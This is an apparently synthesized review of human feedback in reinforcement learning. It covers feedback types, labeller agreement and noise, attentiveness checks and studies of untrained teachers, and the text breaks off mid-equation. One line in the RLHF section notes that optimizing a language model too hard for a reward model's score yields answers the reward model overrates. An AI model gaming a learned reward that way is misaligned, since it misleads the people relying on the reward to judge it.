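# Human feedback in reinforcement learning: whether untrained people improve at giving it, and what their errors cost

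## Kinds of human feedback and how agents learn from them

Human feedback in reinforcement learning is guidance that people give a program, called an agent, while it learns a task such as steering a robot arm, playing a game or writing answers to questions. These people are often non-experts, who may know the task well but have no training in machine learning, robotics or teaching an agent.

Whoever collects such guidance must decide how to handle the teachers' mistakes. People might improve with practice alone. A short course might help them improve faster, but the project would pay for hours that yield no usable feedback. The project can also accept the mistakes and compensate for them, by asking several people the same question or by choosing a learning method that tolerates errors. The right choice depends on whether untrained people get better at guiding agents and on how their errors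 affect the behaviour the agent learns. Both depend heavily on the kind of feedback.

### States, actions, reward and policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. At each step it takes an action in its current state, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

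Mountain Car, a standard test task, illustrates state, actions, reward and policy. A car sits in a valley and must reach the top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is weaker than gravity, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. In the version that Bignold, Cruz and colleagues used with twenty students as teachers in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the state is a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. The lowest point of the valley is at −0.53. The actions are a push left, a push right and no push. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the goal, so fewer steps mean a higher total. The best policy is to push in the direction the car is already moving, and to pick a direction at random when it stands still.

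The reward reveals almost none of this. A good push and a bad push both earn −1, and the difference shows only many steps later, when the car does or does not get over the hill. Working out which earlier actions deserve the credit is the credit assignment problem, and it is the main reason why trial and error takes so long. Many learners handle it with a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. In the common method known as Q-learning, each step moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

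Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

A person who watches the car can shorten the process, because the person can see at once where a push is leading.

### Four kinds of feedback on one car

Suppose the car is at position −0.9 on the left-hand slope, still rolling left, and the agent pushes it right. The push is a mistake because it takes away speed that the car needs for its next run, but it looks sensible because the goal is on the right.

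A teacher who gives evaluative feedback judges what the agent has just done, in this case by saying "no". Bignold and colleagues counted each "no" as −1 and each "yes" as +1 and added it to the reward for that step, so the bad push earns −2 instead of −1. With their learning rate of α = 0.25 and all estimates starting at zero, the estimate for pushing right in that state falls to −0.5 after one try. It would fall to −0.25 without a teacher and stay at 0 if the teacher had mistakenly said "yes".

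Action advice is a suggestion for the agent's next action, such as "left". In the same experiment, the agent took the suggested action when it received one and otherwise chose for itself. Advice is more specific than a verdict, since "no" to a push right leaves two other actions open. It also demands more of the teacher. Bignold and colleagues point out that an adviser usually has to know the right action in advance, while an evaluator only has to recognise a good result.

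To give a demonstration, the teacher drives the car up the hill while the system records each state and the action taken in it. The simplest way to use this record is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the teacher's action from the state. Its known weakness is that small deviations carry the agent into states the teacher never visited, where it has no examples to imitate and its errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated driving would be optimal, then trains a policy on that reward.

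A preference label requires neither driving nor knowledge of the rule. The teacher watches two clips, one in which the car swings high up the left slope before it turns and one in which it stalls halfway, and picks the first. One label says little, but many labels can train a reward model, which assigns a score r to any behaviour. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties scores to choices:

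P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two clips have equal scores, the model predicts that people will pick each one half the time. If one clip scores a point higher, the model predicts that people will pick it about 73 times in 100. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to the labels as closely as possible. The agent then learns from the model's scores as it would from any other reward.

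The pairing of feedback with route is looser than these examples suggest. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by the part of the learner that a person's input changes, and the same "yes" or "no" can go to more than one part. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, tested how much the route matters. While the agent learned from the task's own reward, it also built up a model, Ĥ(s, a), of the approval that a trainer would give to each action, and it used the current state of that model as it went along. One version added the prediction to the reward, with a weight w:

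R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + w · Ĥ(s, a)

The other left the reward alone and used the prediction only to tilt the choice of action:

a = argmax [Q(s, a) + w · Ĥ(s, a)]

Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, trained agents for ten of 500 episodes. Using predicted approval to bias the agent's choice of action beat the same learner without a teacher, whether training began at the start or after 20 or 60 episodes. Adding it to the reward helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the trainer stopped and took about 100 episodes to recover. The learner had summed predicted approval far into the future, as if it were reward, but the trainers had meant their approval as a judgment of a single action. Expert teachers gave the feedback in both cases, so poor teaching cannot explain the difference, and an agent that learns badly from people is weak evidence that they taught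 badly.

### The pipeline for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers train a policy against a reward learned from people's judgements. For language models the judgements are mostly preference labels, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, typically on example answers.
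2. People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher.

Here the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the language model. The third step usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because optimizing the policy too hard for the reward model's score produces answers that the reward model overrates. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model.

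RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or code, developers increasingly reward the model for passing the check. According to Lambert, human preferences mainly shape the style of the language and subtle qualities that are hard to quantify. Human labels are therefore concentrated on tasks that have no answer key to check the labeler against.

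The pipeline also changes what the teacher sees. Someone training the car sees it respond within seconds and can adjust, but someone comparing chat answers usually never sees how the labels affected the model, so practice alone probably teaches them less. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that many people now use "RLHF" as if it meant learning from pairwise comparisons only, which they consider a very limited way to give feedback. Findings about one kind of feedback may not apply to another.

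### Task skill, teaching skill and preferences

The best performer at a task may not be the best teacher of it. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots to wipe a table by either a shorter or a longer route, then used some of them to advise beginners. During its own training, a specialist in the short route earned an average reward of 0.111 per episode, while an all-rounder that had explored both routes earned −0.004. Yet beginners advised by the all-rounder learned faster and ended with more reward than those advised by the specialist. The specialist had hardly any experience of states off the short route, where beginners spend much of their time.

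*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) compared six artificial Pac-Man players as advisers that could suggest a move every fourth step. The lowest scorer, with 2,493 points a game against 3,634 for the highest, was one of the two most helpful teachers. Advisers with steadier scores tended to teach better. A student that gets only occasional advice chooses its own moves in between, so a suggestion that works only when followed by skilled play does it little good.

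Teaching skill, then, is the ability to give feedback from which a particular agent learns well, and it can differ from skill at the task. Results from artificial teachers show that this is possible, but not how often it happens in people. There is direct evidence, however, that people find teaching hard. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, found in experiments with 30 and 36 participants that people had difficulty giving a robot effective demonstrations. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) likewise points to findings that novices often demonstrate too poorly for effective learning, although demonstration is commonly considered natural for them.

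People can also give useful feedback on behaviour that they could not produce themselves, which is the argument for asking non-experts to judge it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sports coach who cannot match the athlete's performance but whose comments still help.

Errors are harder to define when feedback expresses a preference. Mountain Car has a known best policy, so a teacher who approves the wrong push has made an error, but someone who prefers short answers to long ones has not, and may be just the person whose taste the developers want to capture. Metz and colleagues observe that a true reward function may not exist when the output can only be judged subjectively. Training people who judge such output may replace a preference worth learning with the trainer's own. It can still help with slips, inconsistency and mistakes of fact, provided that someone can tell these from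 taste.

### Random and systematic error

Bignold and colleagues gave their teachers half a second per step to press one of two keys. At that pace a person will sometimes make random errors, hitting the wrong key about as often when the agent's push is good as when it is bad. If the share of flipped labels, the noise rate, is η, a correct push earns on average 1 − 2η instead of 1, and a wrong push earns −(1 − 2η). With η = 0.1 the averages are +0.8 and −0.8. The signal is weaker but still has the right sign, and averaging enough labels will reveal it for any η below one half. However, the errors cancel only over repeated labels, so an agent that obeys each piece of advice at once acts on mistakes before they can be averaged out.

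Systematic error skews feedback in the same direction every time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people trained a simulated kitchen robot by reward and punishment, and on average 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive. Most of the teachers favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. In the car example, if a generous teacher gives +1 for every push, the praise cancels the penalty of −1 per step, and the agent has no reason to hurry. If the praise outweighs the penalty, the agent gets the most reward by never reaching the goal. More feedback from the same teacher would only strengthen the mistaken behaviour.

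The Bradley–Terry formula allows for people choosing inconsistently, most often when two options are close, but it has no term for a bias that most of them share. If most labellers favour confident-sounding answers, whether or not the answers are correct, the fitted reward model will score answers higher for sounding confident.

### Where the question came from

Early researchers wanted agents that ordinary users could teach. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) aimed for methods that anyone who knew the task could use, regardless of their expertise in programming or AI. Of the ways to teach an agent, judging its behavior seemed to need the least skill. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) wrote that "Everyone's a critic" in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, but they also urged the field to study the human side of teaching more closely.

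A few years earlier, Thomaz had objected in a doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), that designers based teaching interfaces on intuition and often did not test them on everyday people. Thomaz and colleagues pointed out that most earlier systems assumed people would give feedback in exactly the form the algorithm required. In their kitchen experiment, many participants instead used the reward button to guide the robot towards what it should do next, which the algorithm could not interpret.

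Researchers have since relaxed this assumption, but only partly. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, found that most methods by then allowed for noise in human feedback but still treated people as unbiased and unchanging during the interaction. Such methods cannot account for a teacher improving with practice or getting tired.

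## Measuring how good a person's feedback is

Finding out whether a teacher is improving or getting tired requires measuring how good their feedback is. Metz and colleagues separate seven qualities of feedback. Expressiveness (how fully people can convey what they know and want) and ease (how little effort and time giving feedback takes) matter mostly to the person. Definiteness and context independence belong to the interface. Feedback is definite when the system has information on how reliable its reading is and how sure the person was. It is context-independent when it would have been the same in other circumstances, for example after a different previous question. The agent needs precision (the same feedback when the same thing comes up again), unbiasedness (no errors that lean one way) and informativeness (something the agent had not yet learned).

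A teacher can do well on one quality and badly on another. For example, someone who answers "yes" to every push in Mountain Car gives perfectly precise but useless feedback. The measures that projects commonly use mostly capture precision and bias.

### Checking against a known answer

When a task has a known best action, the obvious measure is accuracy, the share of a person's labels that match that action. In Mountain Car, for example, a program can compare each piece of advice with the rule "push the way the car is moving". This measure is mainly useful in laboratory studies, because anyone who already knows the rule has little need for a human teacher.

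Preference labels are usually judged against an expert's label, which stands in for the right answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a study in which hired labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts. On one set of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time. Because the researchers disagreed so often, even a careful labeller could not have matched them close to 100 per cent of the time.

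Checking annotators against an expert also takes many labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges a share *a* of the items carefully and labels the rest at random. The chance that the annotator agrees with the expert is (1 + c·a)/2, where c is large when both lean strongly the same way on the average item. If most pairs are close calls, c is near zero, and careful and careless annotators both agree with the expert about half the time. On three of the four public datasets examined, telling careful annotators from careless ones took 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator, and a company that can pay experts to check that many could pay them to do the labelling instead. These figures are a best case, because they assume the checker knows how the whole population would split on every pair.

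### Hidden test questions

A cheaper method is to mix in a few items whose answers the project already knows. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive two requirements for these items: the answer should be close to certain, and the item should look like all the others. They found such items by running a reward model over existing comparisons and keeping those on which it was most confident. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded human label more than 90 per cent of the time on the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

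They then tried the questions on 90 annotators recruited online, alongside an older survey method, an item with an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each kind of test item, they compared accuracy on the ordinary items between people who got every test item right and people who missed at least one. The gap was larger with the realistic questions.

Test questions catch carelessness, but they are the easiest items in the set, so they reveal little about a person's judgement on hard ones. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were and included some pairs of identical responses. People gave the top score to 46 of these 48 pairs. When the same annotators rated ordinary pairs again after a delay, they repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases, although most changes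 were small. Test questions can also miss bias. If a reward model that favours long answers picks the questions, a person with the same bias will pass.

A chatbot company that asks its users to choose between two answers cannot plant questions, because the users decide what to ask. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) instead generate one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, then count how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. If a fully attentive user would pick it with probability μ, a user with attentiveness *a* picks it with probability 1/2 + a(μ − 1/2). A user who picks it 60 per cent of the time might be fully attentive, with μ = 0.6, or attentive to only one item in five, with μ = 1. The company therefore has to estimate μ separately, which Cai and Li think takes a few tens of labels from engineers or language experts.

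### Agreement between people

Agreement between labellers is the most widely reported measure because researchers can calculate it without knowing the right answer, as long as two people label the same item. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, the labellers who produced the training data agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, and those in a separate group agreed 77.3 per cent. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4 per cent agreement among experts, with three judging each of 5,651 pairs of research reports.

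Under one strong assumption, these figures translate into an error rate. Suppose each pair has a right answer and two people each miss it with probability e, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

For A = 0.73 the square root is √0.46, or about 0.68, and e comes to about 0.16. Seventy-three per cent agreement thus means that each person is right about 84 per cent of the time. (The equation has a second solution, e = 0.84, in which both people are usually wrong. Agreement alone cannot exclude it.)

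Many papers report agreement as a kappa or alpha, scores on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. When there are two possible labels and each is used half the time, kappa is twice the agreement rate, minus 1, so 71.4 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.43.

A model can match an expert's labels more often than experts match each other, though agreement between experts is often mistaken for an upper limit. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its experts' 71.4 per cent agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels. That agreement implies e of about 0.17, so a model that always chose the right report would match a single expert's label 83 per cent of the time.

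The summary project allows a rough test of the assumption. Its labellers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time, and its researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. If everyone erred independently at the rates these figures imply, the majority vote of three labellers should match a researcher's choice about 79 per cent of the time. The vote actually matched 77 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a single label. So a fair part of the disagreement behaved like random error, which voting reduces.

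This test cannot detect a bias that labellers and researchers share. Suppose four fifths of the pairs are ordinary, and each person gets them wrong one time in ten. In the remaining fifth, the worse answer sounds more confident, and each person chooses it nine times in ten. Two people then agree on 82 per cent of both kinds of pair, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The formula gives an error rate of 0.10, but the true rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. A majority vote of three people lowers it only to about 0.22, because voting increases errors on the misleading pairs, and adding more voters cannot bring it below 0.20.

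Ties distort the inference in the other direction. If 54 per cent of the pairs are true ties that people settle by tossing a coin, and nobody errs on the rest, two people again agree 73 per cent of the time. Ties make up much of the disagreement when people can declare them. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one who agreed less with the others. In 63 per cent of the disagreements among the remaining five, one person declared a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. If a project forces people to choose, those ties look like mistakes.

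### The noisy-choice model

Between a true tie and an obvious choice lies a range of closer and easier calls. The usual way to describe it is the noisy-choice or Boltzmann model, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with one extra number, β, for how sharply a person responds to a difference in value:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not the error rate. A person with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β nearly always chooses the better option. Liu, Cai and colleagues use β as one possible measure of an annotator's commitment.

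A person with β = 1 picks the worse of two answers 45 per cent of the time when the answers are 0.2 points apart, and 5 per cent of the time when they are 3 points apart. Two such people agree on about half of the close pairs and 91 per cent of the clear ones, so they agree on 71 per cent of a batch with equal numbers of each. From that agreement rate, the formula for e gives an error rate of 0.18. The true average is 0.25, and the estimate is too low because the formula is based on the assumption that all pairs are equally hard.

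Most of those errors lose little value, though. A wrong choice on a close pair loses only 0.2 points, so the average loss per close pair is 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 points. The average loss per clear pair is higher, about 0.14 points, even though mistakes there are nine times rarer. Simply counting errors therefore gives too much weight to close pairs.

In the summary project, people agreed less often on harder comparisons. Labellers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65 per cent, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 per cent, for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers agreed with one another 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80 per cent on the easiest, and about 95 per cent on those they had discussed. The higher agreement after discussion suggests that people can settle much of their disagreement by pointing out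 what others have missed, although discussion can also lead people to go along with others.

A well-known fault of the model is that it usually has one fixed β, although Lindner and El-Assady argue that feedback also varies with the person and the setting. Measurement is also difficult because one person's labels can be used to estimate only β multiplied by the difference in value. A careless person judging clear pairs can therefore produce the same labels as a careful person judging close ones.

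### Asking the same person twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend repeating items because it requires no expert or second annotator and does not penalise unusual tastes. In their model, a person gives the same answer twice with probability 1/2 + a(1 − δ)/2, where *a* is again attentiveness and δ is how much even an attentive person wavers. If δ is small, repeating items detects carelessness with fewer items than checking answers against an expert's, especially in datasets with many close pairs.

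Some evidence suggests that δ is not small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called that answer "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". If these people were fully attentive, 68 per cent implies a δ of 0.64. The sample is small, with a margin of roughly ten points either way, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. But people were more consistent when their first preference was strong, as the noisy-choice model predicts, so self-consistency, too, depends on how hard the items are.

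Showing someone the same pair of answers twice doesn't reveal a consistent bias, since a person who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice both times. Reversing the order of the answers the second time does at least identify people who favour whichever comes first.

### Whether the answers are preferences at all

The noisy-choice model assumes that when people contradict themselves, the cause is noise around a real preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that often there is no real preference. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers.

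Their scale starts with the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to click something. The constructed preference is next, which a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information but may change with the wording. The genuine preference is at the top. It is stable, though it can still be weak. A separate category, the measurement artefact, covers answers from people who misread the task. The researchers propose four checks for classifying an answer: show the item again later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, and compare the person's answers on related items.

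They applied the first two to existing data. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, ratings of paraphrased prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases.

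The 44 cases show that such answers exist, but not that they are common, because the researchers picked the cases for being inconsistent. They also sorted the cases by judgement, and tended to count one as a non-attitude when they could not imagine anyone having a preference about it.

Their more worrying result is that the less consistent PluriHarms annotators were also more lenient. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. The abstract describes this gap as the shift in mean ratings that filtering causes, but dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. Even so, errors that lean towards leniency do not cancel out as random ones do, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The consistent annotators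 are not necessarily right, however. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for inconsistency, which may account for part of the link. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

Disagreement can reflect a real difference of opinion, in which case a project that removes it discards a minority's views. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) supports this. The paper describes having people re-examine preference data and then investigating the doubtful labels. Some were plain mistakes. Others came from open-ended requests, such as book or music recommendations, or from people applying different criteria.

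Ghafouri and colleagues accept the point, and their checks partly address it, because two people who consistently hold opposite views both pass. The reply is sound for disagreement between people, but it cannot explain why one person rates the same greeting at 10 and at 100. Repeated ratings cannot distinguish a difference in values from a difference in interpretation. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive, both will be consistent, and the people running the project have to ask them what they meant.

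### How noisy public datasets are

Estimates of noise in public preference data vary widely. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite rates above 20 per cent for many datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate about 39 per cent for Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, which marked 125,334 of 321,600 samples as potentially noisy.

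Nobody re-read those samples, so the 39 per cent measures conflict with a classifier, not human error. Conflict is likely because HH-RLHF consists of comparisons, but Pan and colleagues score each response on its own. When a labeller correctly picks the better of two poor answers, the chosen answer is still poor, so a classifier that scores it alone is likely to disagree with the label. Their other results fit this explanation. They report 48 per cent for SHP, which also consists of comparisons, but only 1 to 6 per cent for PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, where they could use a rating for each response. Liu, Wang and colleagues looked at comparisons from those three sources and found most of them too unclear to judge.

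An error rate of 39 per cent is also doubtful because two labellers who each erred at random that often would agree on only 52 per cent of pairs, barely more than chance. Labellers in other projects agreed on 71 to 77 per cent, which makes such a high error rate hard to believe for trained labellers, though it isn't direct evidence about the people who labelled HH-RLHF.

### Judging by the trained agent

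The last measure is how well the agent performs after learning from the feedback, since the purpose of feedback is to produce a good policy. This can reveal faults that checking single answers would miss, because a demonstration can complete the task and still teach the agent badly. The measure is practical when each teacher trains a separate copy of the same agent, as in many robot and game experiments. The resulting score depends on both the teacher and the learning method.

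For language models, the measure hardly works for individuals, because developers pool labels from many people, often with data from other sources. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to assess one annotator from the result. The measure can still serve as a check on the simpler ones. Labels can be useful even when the people giving them disagree with the experts fairly often. When the summary project left out the workers with poorer agreement, its reward model did not improve, and including labels that people gave with low confidence was still better than omitting them.

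### Showing that a person has improved

To tell whether a person's feedback has improved, the project needs to score it before and after training, with enough test items each time. If training raises one person's accuracy from 73 to 80 per cent, the project needs about 570 items before training and another 570 after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Averaging over many people reduces the number of items each person has to label.

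A test of whether training works also needs a comparison group that spends the same time on the same items without the training. People may improve through practice alone, while fatigue and drifting standards can lower their scores. If the project trains only its lowest scorers, some will also do better the second time merely because they were unlucky the first.

Finally, the items used before and after must be equally hard. The two people with β = 1 agree on 71 per cent of a batch in which half the pairs are close. If only a quarter of the pairs in the next batch are close, their agreement rises to 81 per cent, even though neither has learned anything. The summary project guarded against something similar by including the same kind of comparison, a baseline model's summary against a human-written one, in most batches and checking whether people's preference shifted. To test training, a project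 can prepare two matched sets of items and give half the people one set first and half the other, so that any remaining difference in difficulty cancels out.

None of this helps if the trainers mark the test by their own taste. On a subjective task, a trainee's score can then rise because the trainee has learned what the trainers like.

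## How untrained people give feedback, and how it changes with time

Knowing whether training improves feedback requires knowing how people give it without training. In an early close study of this, the kitchen experiment, Thomaz and colleagues had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake.

### Praise, hints and a picture of the learner

Sophie, a robot that learned by Q-learning, had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 states. At any moment a teacher could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1. Teachers could click on an object to mark a reward as being about that object, but the learning algorithm treated all rewards alike. All but one of the teachers succeeded. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average, so not all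 of them were novices.

People commonly used object rewards as hints about what to do next, although the instructions described rewards as feedback. An object reward given as feedback should concern the object the robot has just used, but for eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards did. In the clearest cases, 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf in front of the robot. No correct step in the recipe ends that way, so the reward makes sense only as a suggestion to pick the object up. Q-learning credits a reward to the action just taken, so a hint about the bowl strengthened whatever the robot had done the moment before.

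Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations for the lean towards praise. People may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on punishment because a Q-learner often shows no immediate reaction to a negative reward. The researchers planned to make the robot visibly undo an action after a negative reward, which should reduce the lean if the second explanation is right. Some of the positive rewards may also have been hints rather than praise, such as a reward for the empty bowl.

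People also changed their behaviour as they watched the robot. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, and for many people it approached or passed one, although the researchers had expected them to lose interest and send fewer rewards. In interviews, people said they had realised that their feedback was working even though the robot did not respond at once. Many described a learner that improves in jumps, which is how a Q-learner looks from outside. Many had also tried the object rewards and stopped using them after noticing that they made no difference.

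Untrained people can work out a good deal about an agent from watching it, but that did not make all of their teaching suit it better. Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones, yet these teachers became more generous as the session went on.

### Advice and verdicts under time pressure

Sophie's teachers used their one channel both to judge and to advise. Bignold and colleagues separated the two in Mountain Car. Ten students judged the car's last push as good or bad, and ten others told it to push left or right next. At each step they could respond within half a second or do nothing, and they could adjust that limit somewhat. None had experience with machine learning, but all had been told the best strategy in a five-minute introduction. The students stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they grew tired of helping.

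The advice was almost twice as accurate as the verdicts, and advisers responded at nearly twice the share of steps. Evaluators again leaned towards praise. On average, 66 per cent of their verdicts were positive, and no evaluator's share was below 57 per cent.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that timing causes most of the gap in accuracy. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual delay between an event and a person's feedback on it at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so with a 0.5-second window many responses will arrive a step late. Late advice does little harm, because the right direction seldom changes from one step to the next, but a late evaluation is applied to a later push than the one the person was judging.

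Suppose the car is rolling left, the untrained agent picks one of its three actions at random, and the teacher judges perfectly but always one step late. The teacher says "yes" a third of the time, and the next action is correct a third of the time, so the chance that the verdict fits the action it lands on is

(1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9

or about 56 per cent. If the same teacher says "left" one step late, the advice stays right until the car turns round. This imaginary teacher is nearly twice as accurate when advising as when judging, with the same knowledge and the same reactions.

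Advisers made most of their errors in the middle of the track, where the best action changes, which supports the timing explanation for advice. Evaluators' errors had no obvious pattern. But nobody varied the time limit, so lateness remains a hypothesis. Advisers could also apply one rule repeatedly, whereas evaluators had to check each action against it. The introduction had given everyone the rule, so advisers did not face the main difficulty of advising, which is knowing the right action beforehand. The comparison might come out differently if teachers had to work out the solution themselves.

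Bignold and colleagues treated p-values up to 0.1146 as significant, instead of the usual 0.05, citing their small sample. Their threshold is exactly the p-value of one of their own comparisons, on how well people felt the agent followed their advice. At 0.05, neither that difference nor the difference in how often people responded (p = 0.11) is significant. The accuracy result remains significant by a wide margin, with a t-score of 14.58.

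The researchers limited each student to a single episode so that nobody would become too familiar with the task. This is the more important limit here, because the experiment cannot show whether they would have got better at it.

### Judging an action against what the agent usually does

Bignold and colleagues counted a verdict as wrong whenever it disagreed with the best policy. If the car has been pushing the wrong way for some time and then coasts, a teacher's "yes" to the coasting counts as wrong, though the teacher may only mean that coasting is better than pushing the wrong way.

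MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge in this way. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. The researchers told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed them what that meant. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. The dog repeated its usual behaviour for two rounds, but in the third every dog took the detour, so all participants rated the same first step from the same place, on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

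The researchers call this policy-dependent feedback and model it with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose the walk through the green is worth 2 points, the detour 6 and the best path 10. If the dog always walks through the green, V is 2 and the detour earns +4. If it always takes the detour, V is 6 and the detour earns 0. If it always takes the best path, V is 10 and the detour earns −4.

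This teacher has reported the detour's value without error, relative to a baseline, V, that moved. Adding V back to the three ratings gives 4 + 2, 0 + 6 and −4 + 10, which is 6 each time, so a learner that keeps track of the baseline can recover the value. The teacher would still fail a consistency check badly, because the same step gets praise, silence and a scolding. The average of the three ratings is zero, which gives no information about the detour.

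Praise fades for the same reason. Suppose the dog chooses only between the green and the best path, and takes the best path with probability p. Then V = 2 + 8p, and taking the best path earns 10 − V = 8(1 − p) points of praise. That is 6 points if the dog takes the best path one time in four, 4 points if it does so half the time, and 0.8 points if it does so nine times in ten.

The ratings fit the model only partly. The model predicts that people whose dog had always taken the detour would rate it about zero, but they rated it −18.3. The ratings also varied widely within each group, and only the group with the bad dog differed reliably from the other two. People apparently judge an action against both the agent's past behaviour and what they want from it, or they lose patience when the agent fails to improve.

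Whether this feedback helps depends on the learning method. TAMER, the method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict how much approval each action would receive and picks the action with the highest prediction. If the detour earned +4 early on and praise for the best path has since faded to 0.8, a TAMER agent may go back to the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case of such unlearning on a robot. Their own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback to adjust the policy directly:

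Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

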